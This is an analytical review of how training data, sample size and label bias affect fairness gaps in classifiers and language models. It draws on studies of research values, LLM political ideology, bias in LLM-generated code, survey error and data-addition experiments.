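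Comparing engineers with one another can't reveal an assumption that all of them hold. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for such assumptions in what researchers write. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and recorded the values the papers' sentences expressed.

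*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives figures from the 2021 version of the study. Performance was the most common value, present in 87% of the papers, followed by building on earlier work. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common.

In the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argues that technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. For instance, ranking models by average accuracy can favour a majority over a minority, as Kirat and colleagues' experiment showed, even if the researcher only wants the model to perform well and wishes nobody harm.

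The count covers the values authors express in influential papers, which may partly reflect what reviewers expect, and it does not trace any of those values into a product. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the search to abstracts from other areas of computer science, but leaves for later work whether the values correlate with funding or author seniority. The evidence for a shared preference is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its effects on people.

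### Language models compared by their makers

If makers' outlooks reach their systems, chatbots from different countries and companies should describe the same politicians differently. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how 19 models from 2024 described 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported.

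Asking a model for its political opinions is unreliable because small changes in wording can change the answer. The researchers instead asked each model to tell them about a person, such as the whistleblower Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.

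One dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish lay towards the progressive end, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to leaders of China, North Korea and the Soviet Union.

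The differences between languages do not fit the paper's title well. A model has the same creators whether someone addresses it in Russian or Spanish, so their attitudes cannot easily explain why its assessment of a politician changes. Differences in what people have written in each language are a more likely cause. Comparing American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese changes both the maker and the language, and Chinese companies may also be complying with government restrictions.

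Comparing American models with one another in English is more informative because it holds country and language constant. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences among these models too, over progressive values. Companies' choices of data and later training probably explain much of this, whether or not anyone intended the result. At least one model, the German-led Teuken, was deliberately built to reflect European values, and it stood out at the progressive end in French and Spanish.

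A weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference in scores could come from how the model rates praise as well as from how it writes about politicians.

Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports the study as evidence that models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. The evidence for countries is good if "outlook" includes the texts a country produces, but weaker if it means the engineers' own beliefs.

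### When a language model writes the code

Programmers increasingly ask language models to write code, so a rule in a screening program may have no human author. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) points out that bias can then enter the program's logic directly. For example, a bank employee might ask for a function that rates loan applicants and get one that deducts ten points from anyone over 65. More loan records would not change that rule, because it did not come from the bank's records. But unlike the bias in Johnson's example, the rule is written in the code, so a careful reviewer can delete it.

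*Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey, describes an early test of the models Codex, InCoder and CodeGen. Codex and InCoder produced code that linked certain religions and ethnic groups, including Muslims, with the word "disgusting". The researchers designed their prompts to uncover prejudice, so the test shows what these older models could produce more than what they would write for an ordinary request.

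Later researchers have used more realistic tasks. According to *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), studies have consistently found biases related to ethnicity, age, region, gender, education and employment. These biases are not all necessarily unfair. Education should be a criterion in a function that shortlists surgeons, but probably not in one that shortlists cleaners. A test that counts every use of such an attribute as bias will exaggerate the problem.

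*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for how common biased functions are and a measure of how much each attribute contributes. Biased functions are harder to repair than biased text. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) explains that methods developed for ordinary language do not carry over directly, because code has to obey strict rules of syntax and meaning. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* suggests intervening earlier, by checking the reasoning a model writes out before it produces code.

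The person asking for code may also be at a disadvantage. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* investigates whether a model's code varies with the developer's demographic characteristics even on purely technical tasks. In tests of some earlier models that the 2025 survey describes, giving instructions in Chinese instead of English lowered the share of Python tasks solved at the first attempt by an average of 17.2% for base models and 14.3% for those tuned to follow instructions. More training examples in Chinese might well narrow that gap, but they would not change a rule already in a bank's software.

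The distinction between biased programmers and biased data is much less meaningful for code of this kind, because the model that wrote it learned most of its habits from data. Cowgill and colleagues' finding about shared errors may matter more. If many companies get their screening functions from the same few models, an applicant whom one company wrongly rejects is likely to face the same error at the next.

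## What a larger sample can and cannot correct in theory

Representative data made the programs in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment less biased. A company with a biased classifier may instead take the simpler step of collecting more data of the kind it already has. Whether this narrows a gap between groups depends on the kind of error that causes the gap.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts. If a bank draws many random samples of 1,000 past borrowers and trains a classifier on each, the classifiers will differ slightly, so the same applicant may pass with some and fail with others. The typical prediction for an applicant is the answer that most of the classifiers give.

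- Variance is the error that arises when individual classifiers depart from the typical prediction.
- Statistical bias is the error that arises when the typical prediction departs from the best one the features allow.
- Noise is the error that even the best prediction makes, because people with identical files don't all behave alike.

If V, B and N stand for these three errors, the gap between groups A and B is

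gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|.

A larger sample reduces variance because each unusual borrower has less influence on the result, so classifiers trained on different samples become more alike. It does not reduce noise. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, 5% of salaried workers and 20% of seasonal workers default. If the files don't show who is seasonal, the bank's most accurate prediction is that all of them will repay. That prediction is wrong four times as often for seasonal workers, even if the bank has a million files.

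Statistical bias persists when the model has the wrong shape. If risk falls steadily with income in group A but is high at both ends of the income range in group B, a straight-line model will fit A but not B. Chen and colleagues measure this error at a given sample size, so some of it can disappear if the model becomes more flexible as data accumulate. The part that remains with unlimited data is statistical bias in the strict sense.

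More records reduce variance, but reducing statistical bias takes a different model, and reducing noise takes new information about each person. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved, however, that an extra feature can make predictions worse if the label is biased. Chen and colleagues show that if the groups differ in noise, even the best possible classifier has a gap between them on average. Without new information, the builder can close that gap only by adding statistical bias or variance.

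### Three worked cases

Chen and colleagues describe how a group's error falls with its number of examples, *n*, by the curve

error = floor + α/*n*^β.

The floor combines noise with the statistical bias that remains no matter how large the sample is. In a simple example, α is 20 and β is 1. A dataset has 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the builder then collects ten times as many of each.

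| Floors | Errors at first (A, B) | Gap | Errors with ten times the data (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for both | 0.102, 0.120 | 0.018 | 0.100, 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 for A, 0.15 for B | 0.102, 0.170 | 0.068 | 0.100, 0.152 | 0.052 |
| 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B | 0.152, 0.120 | 0.032 | 0.150, 0.102 | 0.048 |

When the floors are equal, B's whole disadvantage comes from having fewer examples, and ten times the data removes nine-tenths of it. Collecting 8,000 more examples from B alone would remove all of it with less than a tenth of the effort.

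When B has the higher floor, more data helps a little, but the gap never falls below 0.05.

When A, the majority group, has the higher floor, more data widens the gap and leaves A with the higher error. Both groups' errors fall, but B's falls further. If the builder had started with only 3,200 examples from A and 356 from B, both errors would have been about 0.156, and an audit would have found no gap, because B's shortage of data would have offset A's higher floor.

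A builder seldom knows which case applies. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate because the shrinking part of the error tends to dominate at practical sample sizes. In their test on income data, one gap fell by 40% as the training set grew tenfold, but they did not expect it to vanish. The error can also fall more slowly than in the table. If β is 0.5, ten times the data removes about two-thirds of the shrinking part.

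### More records with the wrong label

All of this takes the recorded outcomes as correct. Chen and colleagues expressly leave historical bias in the labels out of their analysis.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit some offence, but police records put the figure at 30% for one group because officers watch it more closely. The recorded gap is ten percentage points and the true gap is zero. With *n* people sampled from each group, the standard error of the recorded gap, which measures how much it varies from sample to sample, is

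√(0.2 × 0.8/*n* + 0.3 × 0.7/*n*).

With 100 people per group, the standard error is 6.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22 and includes the true value of zero, so a careful analyst would conclude that there might be no difference. With 10,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.6 points and the interval runs from about 8.8 to 11.2. The analyst can now be almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist. A model trained on more of these records likewise estimates the wrong number more precisely.

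### Meng's identity

A sample can also mislead when every record is accurate but the wrong people are in it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in an average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ.

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people in the data and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between that quantity and whether a person is in the data.

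The derivation is short. Let *R* be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let *Y* be the value of interest. The sample average is the population average of *RY* divided by the population average of *R*. Subtracting the population average of *Y* leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by the average of *R*. That average is *f* = *n*/*N*, and the covariance is ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ. Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It requires no assumption about how people came to be in the sample, though Meng assumes that their recorded values can be trusted.

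In a random sample, ρ is tiny, roughly 1/√*N*. In other samples, even a small ρ can produce a large error. From a large survey about the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered such a survey, the error would have been about 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, while the usual margin of error would have been less than a tenth of a point. A random sample of only 400 people has the same typical error, 0.5/√400 = 0.025.

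The middle term shrinks as *n* grows, but ρ can grow in size at the same time. Suppose half of a population supports a candidate, and 0.9% of supporters and 1.1% of opponents answer a survey. Supporters then make up 45% of respondents. If the organisers double both response rates, that share stays at 45%, because ρ grows in size from about 0.010 to 0.014 and cancels the reduction in the middle term. More responses reduce the error only if they come from a better mix of people, or if the survey reaches nearly everyone.

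Meng's formula concerns averages, and he leaves the harder problem of making predictions about individuals for later work. But a group's base rate is an average, so a bank that estimates base rates only from people who applied is exposed to the same error. If ρ differs between two groups, the bank may find a gap where none exists.

### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can seldom calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true average. Official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made this possible. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys with those counts.

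| Survey | Usual number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The largest survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had essentially no chance of containing it.

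Bradley and colleagues express the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be expected to have the same mean squared error:

*n*_eff = *n*/(*N* − *n*) × 1/ρ²,

where both *n* and ρ take account of any weights the survey gives its respondents. For Delphi-Facebook in April 2021, the result was less than 10. A rough check gives a similar answer. When about half of adults have had a vaccine dose, σ is about 0.5, so an error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of (0.5/0.17)² ≈ 9 people.

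Part of the error came from who answered. People with no education beyond high school made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Delphi-Facebook sample, even after weighting, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. But education and race can't explain all of the error, because Household Pulse weighted its answers by both and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Axios-Ipsos recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. They made up only 21 of the 995 respondents in one round, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

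The results don't show that small surveys are reliable, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. The CDC's counts could be wrong, so the researchers also calculated the results with those counts 5% and 10% higher or lower.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, accepts that a large sample does not guarantee that the data are suitable, but defends careful uses of the Facebook survey. It cites researchers who compared the survey with other data before using it to study safety measures in schools, and found good agreement. That is a fair defence of checking a dataset for a particular purpose. A more general defence, that the survey is meant for comparing places and dates, is weaker because the survey's error grew over the months, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

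In India, a larger survey was also less accurate than a smaller one. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with about 25,000 responses had an average error of 37% in its estimates of vaccine uptake, while one with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%.

### How much one group's data helps another

In the worked cases, each group's error depended only on its own examples. Most classifiers learn from everyone at once, so examples from group A may also improve predictions for group B. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this. In slightly simplified notation, the error of group *g* is approximately

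*a*_g/*n*_g^p + *b*_g/*n*^q + floor_g,

where *n*_g is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups together. The constants *a*_g and *b*_g measure how much each kind of data matters.

If the bank trains a separate model for each group, other groups' records are useless and *b* is zero. If group membership has no bearing on default and the model reflects that, *a* is zero and a record from one group is as useful as a record from another. Many tasks probably fall in between. For instance, income might affect the risk of default in the same way in both groups, while the overall level of risk differs. The bank can then use everyone's records to estimate the effect of income, but it can estimate B's overall level of risk only from B's own records.

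Rolf and colleagues use the model to find the best mix of groups for a dataset of fixed size. If *p*, *q* and *a* are the same for every group, the mix with the lowest average error over the whole population gives a small minority a larger share of the data than its share of the population. When *p* is 1, each group's share of the data should be proportional to the square root of its population share. For groups of 90% and 10%, the square roots are about 0.95 and 0.32, so the minority should make up 25% of the examples.

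In the worked case with equal floors, this means using 7,500 examples from A and 2,500 from B instead of 9,000 and 1,000. With the same total number of records, the part of the average error above the floor falls from 0.0040 to 0.0032, and the gap falls from 0.018 to 0.005. A's error rises by less than 0.0005, because the last 1,500 examples from a large group improve the model very little. Even a builder who wants only the lowest average error therefore has no reason to settle for a tiny share of minority data.

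This result depends on *a* being equal across groups, an assumption that the real datasets Rolf and colleagues examined fit less closely. When a model classified photographs by whether their subject travels by air or by land, pictures of vehicles hardly helped it classify animals, and vice versa. In a set of skin images, data from younger patients did little to help the model with patients aged 55 and over, but data from older patients did help it with younger ones. For book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number in each genre.

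The constants are also hard to estimate from a small sample. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of book reviews and used each to recommend a mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000 reviews. On average, the recommended mixes gave the worse-off genre a lower error than equal shares or the population's proportions did. But the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across the pilot samples.

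*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes that how much a group's share of the data matters depends on how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation, and reports that this matches results across diverse datasets and models. It also warns that people could misuse the finding to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

### Errors in measuring the gap

A group that is small in the training data is often small in the test data too, which makes the measured gap unreliable. With ten people in a group, one more mistake raises the error rate by ten percentage points. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) counted 286 ways to divide ten cases among correct flags, incorrect flags, correct passes and incorrect passes. In 11 of them, everyone has the outcome, so the false positive rate can't be calculated. In experiments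 on census data and the COMPAS scores, they found significant distortion with fewer than 50 cases and very little with about 100.

Briscoe and colleagues suggest stabilising a small group's figures by adding a few imaginary cases that follow the pattern of everyone else. This brought the figures closer to the full group's in every experiment they ran, but it also pulls them towards everyone else's. With ten real cases and ten imaginary ones, half of any real difference in how often each kind of mistake occurs would disappear on average. This is a problem if the aim is to find such differences.

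Chance also tends to exaggerate gaps, because the size of a gap can't be negative. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of people in every group, and an auditor tests it on 50 people from each. The measured error rates of two groups will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, and those of the best and worst of ten groups by about 17. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, even when performance is identical across groups. A company that enlarges its test set may therefore report a smaller gap even though its classifier has not changed.

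Auditors often flag a group if its rate of favourable decisions differs from everyone else's by more than a fixed amount, such as ten percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real differences in large ones. The paper replaces the fixed limit with a statistical test that allows for the group's size. If a bank refuses half of all applicants, nine or more refusals in a group of ten would count as evidence of a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, a group in which everyone was refused would need at least 35 members to count as evidence, because everyone in a smaller group could too easily be refused by chance.

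In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range below such a limit the "no-power zone". A group in that range may face severe discrimination that no test of this kind can detect, so a finding of "no significant gap" should not count as evidence of fair treatment. The problem is worst for groups defined by several traits, such as Black women over 50, because each added trait makes the group smaller. Leaving small groups out of the audit avoids false alarms, but then nobody checks how the system treats them.

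The number of cases an auditor needs to detect a difference in accuracy between two groups varies enormously. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) calculate this number for several face-recognition systems in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*. One system recognised 81.56% of Asian women and 94.44% of Asian men, a difference that about 100 cases would reveal. The same system recognised 96.00% of Indian women and 96.11% of Indian men, a difference that would take more than 500,000 cases to detect. They propose using this number as a measure of bias, where a smaller number means more bias. But a difference that takes 10,000 cases to detect could still harm many people if the system scans millions of faces.

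Even a very large test set shows only how one model behaves. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, point out that a different training sample might have produced a model with a different gap. This matters to a bank that retrains its classifier every year. The bank could retrain many times on resampled data to see how much the gap varies, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but that takes a lot of computing. Rudoler and colleagues instead estimate, with a margin of error, the gap that would result if decisions followed the true relationship between the features and the recorded outcome.

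## Experiments that add data to classifiers

A bank that wants more data for its classifier can add records of more of its own past borrowers, look for borrowers from a group it has few records of, or buy records from another bank. These affect different parts of the classifier's error. Researchers have tried all three, and their results often seem to conflict.

### More cases from the same source

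Li, Goel and Ash (2022), in *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, used about 1.5 million cases that ended in a criminal conviction in the US state of Wisconsin between 2000 and 2018. Their models predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The models used seven features covering sex, age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. They drew training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 cases from the rest, with 300 random samples of each size. They trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features to get a score, and XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees.

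With logistic regression, 500 times as much data changed neither the accuracy nor the gaps between Black and white defendants. With XGBoost, the smallest training sets produced the largest gap in false positive rates but the smallest gap in false negative rates. Most of the differences were under one percentage point.

Even when the researchers trained XGBoost on 70% of all the cases, it wrongly flagged 24.5% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 21.6% of the white ones. About a third of its predictions were wrong. A model can probably learn most of the predictive information in seven features from a thousand cases, so more data would remove little variance.

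The comparison of training sizes covers only the two largest groups, though. A random sample of 1,000 cases includes about 225 Black defendants, but only about 43 Native Americans and 9 Asians. Native American defendants had the highest false positive rate, at 32.7%, and more data might have helped such small groups more than it helped the large ones. The test outcomes came from the same court records as the training outcomes, so the experiment could not reveal label bias.

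Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect when they used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The false negative rate was higher for women, and adding training data shrank the gap between women and men by 40%. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 in the false positive rate.

Adding data may have helped more here than in Wisconsin because the income model had more to learn and fewer examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues used 105 features, and only a tenth of the women were high earners, so a sample of 1,000 people contained about 33 high-earning women. A sample of 1,000 Wisconsin cases contained about 105 Black defendants who reoffended.

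In a third dataset, the same researchers used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. More data narrowed the gaps between some ethnic groups. But more data did not seem to help among cancer patients, where error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnicity. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead.

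Adding information also carries risks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that in Wisconsin, adding race as a feature widened the gaps with little or no gain in accuracy, while adding facts about each defendant's postal district, such as household income, narrowed them. An earlier study of the COMPAS data had found that neighbourhood information widened the gaps.

### Bias amplification

A model can also produce a larger gap than the one in its data. Researchers call this bias amplification. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to work by Zhao and colleagues on software that recognises what is happening in a picture.

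Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues studied bias amplification with pictures of clothes, animals and objects (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, 2022). They randomly assigned each kind of picture to one of two classes, then created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some pictures. They could set the bias in the data exactly by inverting more pictures in one class than in the other.

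Suppose the two classes are the same size, and the researchers invert 30% of the pictures in class 1 and 70% of those in class 2. Then 70% of the ordinary pictures and 30% of the inverted ones belong to class 1, a gap of 40 percentage points. If a model assigns 75% of the ordinary pictures and 25% of the inverted ones to class 1, it has widened the gap to 50 points.

Their measure of amplification averages these shifts over every group and class:

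amplification = average of ±(share the model assigns to the class − share that belongs to it).

The sign is positive where the group is overrepresented in the class and negative where it is underrepresented. In the example, all four shifts are 0.05, so the amplification is 0.05. A score of zero means only that the model is as biased as its data, which may be very biased.

The models amplified partial biases consistently, mainly when a picture's group was easier to recognise than its class. Models trained on very small or very large datasets amplified bias less than those trained on medium-sized ones. A model trained on very few pictures may not learn to use the colours. With more pictures, it may learn that easy clue first, and with many more, it may learn to recognise the objects themselves. If so, enlarging a small dataset could increase amplification before reducing it.

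Hall and colleagues chose inverted colours because a model can identify them almost perfectly, whereas real groups are often harder to detect. In Wisconsin, the models were not given defendants' race and did not amplify the racial gap. XGBoost flagged 37.3% of Black defendants and 32.6% of white ones, a gap of 4.7 points, which is smaller than the 6.1-point gap in their recorded reoffending rates.

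### More cases from one group

The best-known argument for collecting data on a particular group comes from face analysis. In their *Gender Shades* audit, Buolamwini and Gebru found that several commercial programs were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for other people. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the audit in 2019, after the companies had released new versions, and found that errors had fallen most for darker-skinned women.

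More varied training pictures probably helped, but a new version of a classifier can also have a different model, training settings or threshold, and the auditors could see only the results. The companies also knew from the first audit which groups to improve. The second audit therefore shows that companies could narrow the gap quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from data.

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 13,244 book reviews, predicting each rating from the review's text. Of these reviews, 18% were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. Adding reviews in the same proportions reduced both errors, but the difference between them remained.

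The researchers then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, reversing the gap. However, the researchers had left out most of the roughly 10,900 reviews of men's books, so the model may also have become worse at predicting those.

#### When adding women widens the gap

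In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with Dutch census records. They trained models on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women, with 50 random samples at each size. As they added women, the gap between the sexes grew on every measure except the one for how well a model ranks people. It also grew when they fixed the number of women and added men.

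Sex was one of the features in these models. A model trained on data from only two women can learn little about women in general, so it treats a woman much like a man with the same record. With data from 100 women, it can learn that women have the favourable outcome less often and give women lower scores as a result.

The researchers tested this explanation by altering the data so that 90% of men and 10% of women had the favourable outcome. Models trained on small samples then gave sex little weight, and their gaps were up to 38 percentage points smaller than the gap with the full data. When both sexes had the favourable outcome half the time, sample size made almost no difference.

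Zhioua and colleagues conclude that small samples understate discrimination. This warning is useful to a company that tests a trial version trained on a small sample and then trains the final version on far more data. But "understate" is slightly misleading, because the trial version does treat the groups more equally than the final one does.

More data helped when the researchers also corrected for the bias. Reweighting, the method Amsterdam's data scientists used, brought the gap close to zero on the altered data, but only with a fairly large training set.

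#### Choosing which women to add

Adding only women who had the favourable outcome narrowed the gap. Suppose a dataset has 20 women, 6 of whom (30%) repaid a loan. Adding 20 more women from the same source would keep the repayment rate at about 30%, or 12 out of 40. Adding 20 women who all repaid would raise it to 65%, or 26 out of 40.

Whether to add the extra cases is a value choice. If prejudice lowered the recorded figure, they might compensate for it. If the figure was right, the extra cases teach the model a false base rate, and the bank may lend to women who cannot repay.

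Li, Goel and Ash also tried to balance outcomes, with a very different result. They created five versions of the Wisconsin training data by deleting cases:

- about a third as many white defendants as Black ones;
- equal numbers of each;
- equal reoffending rates;
- a difference in reoffending rates of 12 percentage points instead of 6;
- equal numbers of Black and white defendants among both those who reoffended and those who did not.

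The last version produced the largest unfairness of the five, although it looks the fairest. The researchers leave the reason to future work. One likely reason is that balancing outcomes can stop a model from learning that a group has a higher base rate, but their models did not use race, so they could not learn this directly anyway. Deleting white defendants, who reoffended less often, also raised the share of reoffenders in the training data, which may have led the models to flag more people.

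#### Removing a group altogether

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports a more drastic experiment. The researchers removed the entire disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. Separately, they left everyone in the training data but changed a fifth of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

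| Data and groups compared | Original data | Group removed | A fifth of favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Income, married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 |
| COMPAS, white and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 |
| Local crime rates, white and other | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit, over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 |
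| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 |

Removing the group significantly widened the gap in only two cases, both involving women, and significantly narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people. In the income data, changing a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm as removing every woman.

The models did not receive group as a feature, so a model trained only on men could still apply what it had learned about education and jobs to women. This works as long as the features mean much the same for both groups. Earlier research by Farrand and colleagues, described in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023), also found that group imbalance had little effect until it became extreme, such as 99.9% to 0.1%.

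The 2025 experiment also combined the two problems. When a fifth of the favourable labels were wrong, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap with the disadvantaged group left out than with it included. Only one of these differences was clearly larger than the variation between training runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving the group out.

The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest saving scarce, carefully labelled records of disadvantaged groups for testing, where even a small number can be useful.

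### Cases from a different source

A hospital with too few patients from some group may use records from other hospitals. Judy Hanwen Shen, Deborah Raji and Irene Chen found that, in medical data, adding records from other sources can reduce a model's accuracy, including for the group for which it was already least accurate. They call this the data addition dilemma. More records reduce variance, but records from a different source can introduce a new error.

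Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the death rate in a small group of its patients. The true rate is 10%, and the hospital has 100 records. It adds 900 records from another hospital and uses the death rate across all 1,000 as its estimate.

| | Systematic error | Error from chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 100 records | 0 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| With 900 records from a hospital where the rate is 11% | 0.9 points | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |
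| With 900 records from a hospital where the rate is 15% | 4.5 points | 1.1 points | 4.6 points |

Adding records from the similar hospital cuts the error by more than half, while adding records from the dissimilar one increases it by about half. A hundred times as many records from the dissimilar hospital would only move the average closer to 15%. The larger hospital group could still get better predictions from the same merged data if its patients are similar across all its sites.

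Even records from one court system can differ over time as if they came from different sources. Li, Goel and Ash trained models on two years of Wisconsin cases at a time and tested each on later cases. The gap in false positive rates fell from 8 percentage points for the earliest years to less than 2 for the latest, although the models' ability to rank defendants by risk hardly changed. When they tested every model on the same mix of years, the models trained on older cases had much larger gaps.

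Incomplete early records were part of the problem. The average number of prior offences on file was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000, so a defendant with a clean record in 2000 might have had old convictions that nobody had entered in the database. A court that adds old files to get more data could therefore widen the gap. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the researchers never mixed old cases with new ones.

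They also compared separate models for Black and white defendants with a joint model trained on everyone. With separate XGBoost models, the false positive rate was 29.5% for Black defendants and 19.8% for white ones. The joint model reduced the gap from 9.7 points to about 3. But it missed more of the Black defendants who reoffended, 47.9% instead of 41.0%, and its overall accuracy for Black defendants was slightly lower. Adding the other groups' cases mainly lowered Black defendants' predicted risk, without helping the model distinguish those who would reoffend from those who would not.

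### A larger pool of examples for a medical model

More data can also be useful without training. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that can read medical images. They showed a model a few solved examples with each new case and compared several ways of choosing the examples from a pool. Their own method picks examples that resemble the new case and are balanced by group and diagnosis.

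When the pool doubled from 2,500 to 5,000, the gap in accuracy between the racial groups with the best and worst results shrank for every method.

| Examples shown to the model | Gap with pool of 2,500 | Gap with pool of 5,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 points | 23.3 points | −11.6 |
| Chosen at random | 32.5 points | 21.5 points | −11.0 |
| Most similar to the new case | 38.0 points | 23.3 points | −14.7 |
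| Balanced by group and diagnosis | 36.5 points | 21.5 points | −14.9 |

The researchers conclude that more data generally reduces racial gaps, but the top row makes this doubtful. The model in that row saw no examples, so a larger pool could not have helped it, yet its gap shrank by 11.6 points. Something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the patients in them. The larger pool can therefore account for at most about 3 of the 14.9 points, and by this comparison random examples did slightly worse than none.

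Other figures in the study suggest that chance played a large part. In its main experiment, the racial gap without examples was only 11.3 points. The study reports the gap with eight balanced examples as 7.1 points in one place and 4.2 in another. If one racial group had few test patients, changes in a handful of answers could move the gap this much. A better test would use the same patients each time, draw several pools of each size and subtract any change that also occurs without examples.

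### Three experiments on the same census data

Some of the disagreement about adding data remains even when researchers use the same dataset. Three of the studies used American census income records and compared men with women.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhioua and colleagues | *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers changed | Raised the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 | Raised the sample in steps | Removed all women from training |
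| Was sex a feature? | No | Yes | No |
| High earners among men and women | 30% and 10% | Altered to 90% and 10% | 31% and 11% |
| Effect on the gap | Fell by 40% | Grew on most measures | Grew from 8 to 21 points |

The results are consistent given these differences. Chen and colleagues' model could not use sex directly, so extra records mainly helped it recognise high earners, including the few women among them. Zhioua and colleagues gave their models sex as a feature and made it an extremely good predictor, so extra records led the models to rely on it. Removing all the women from the data took away the examples that had helped Chen and colleagues' model.

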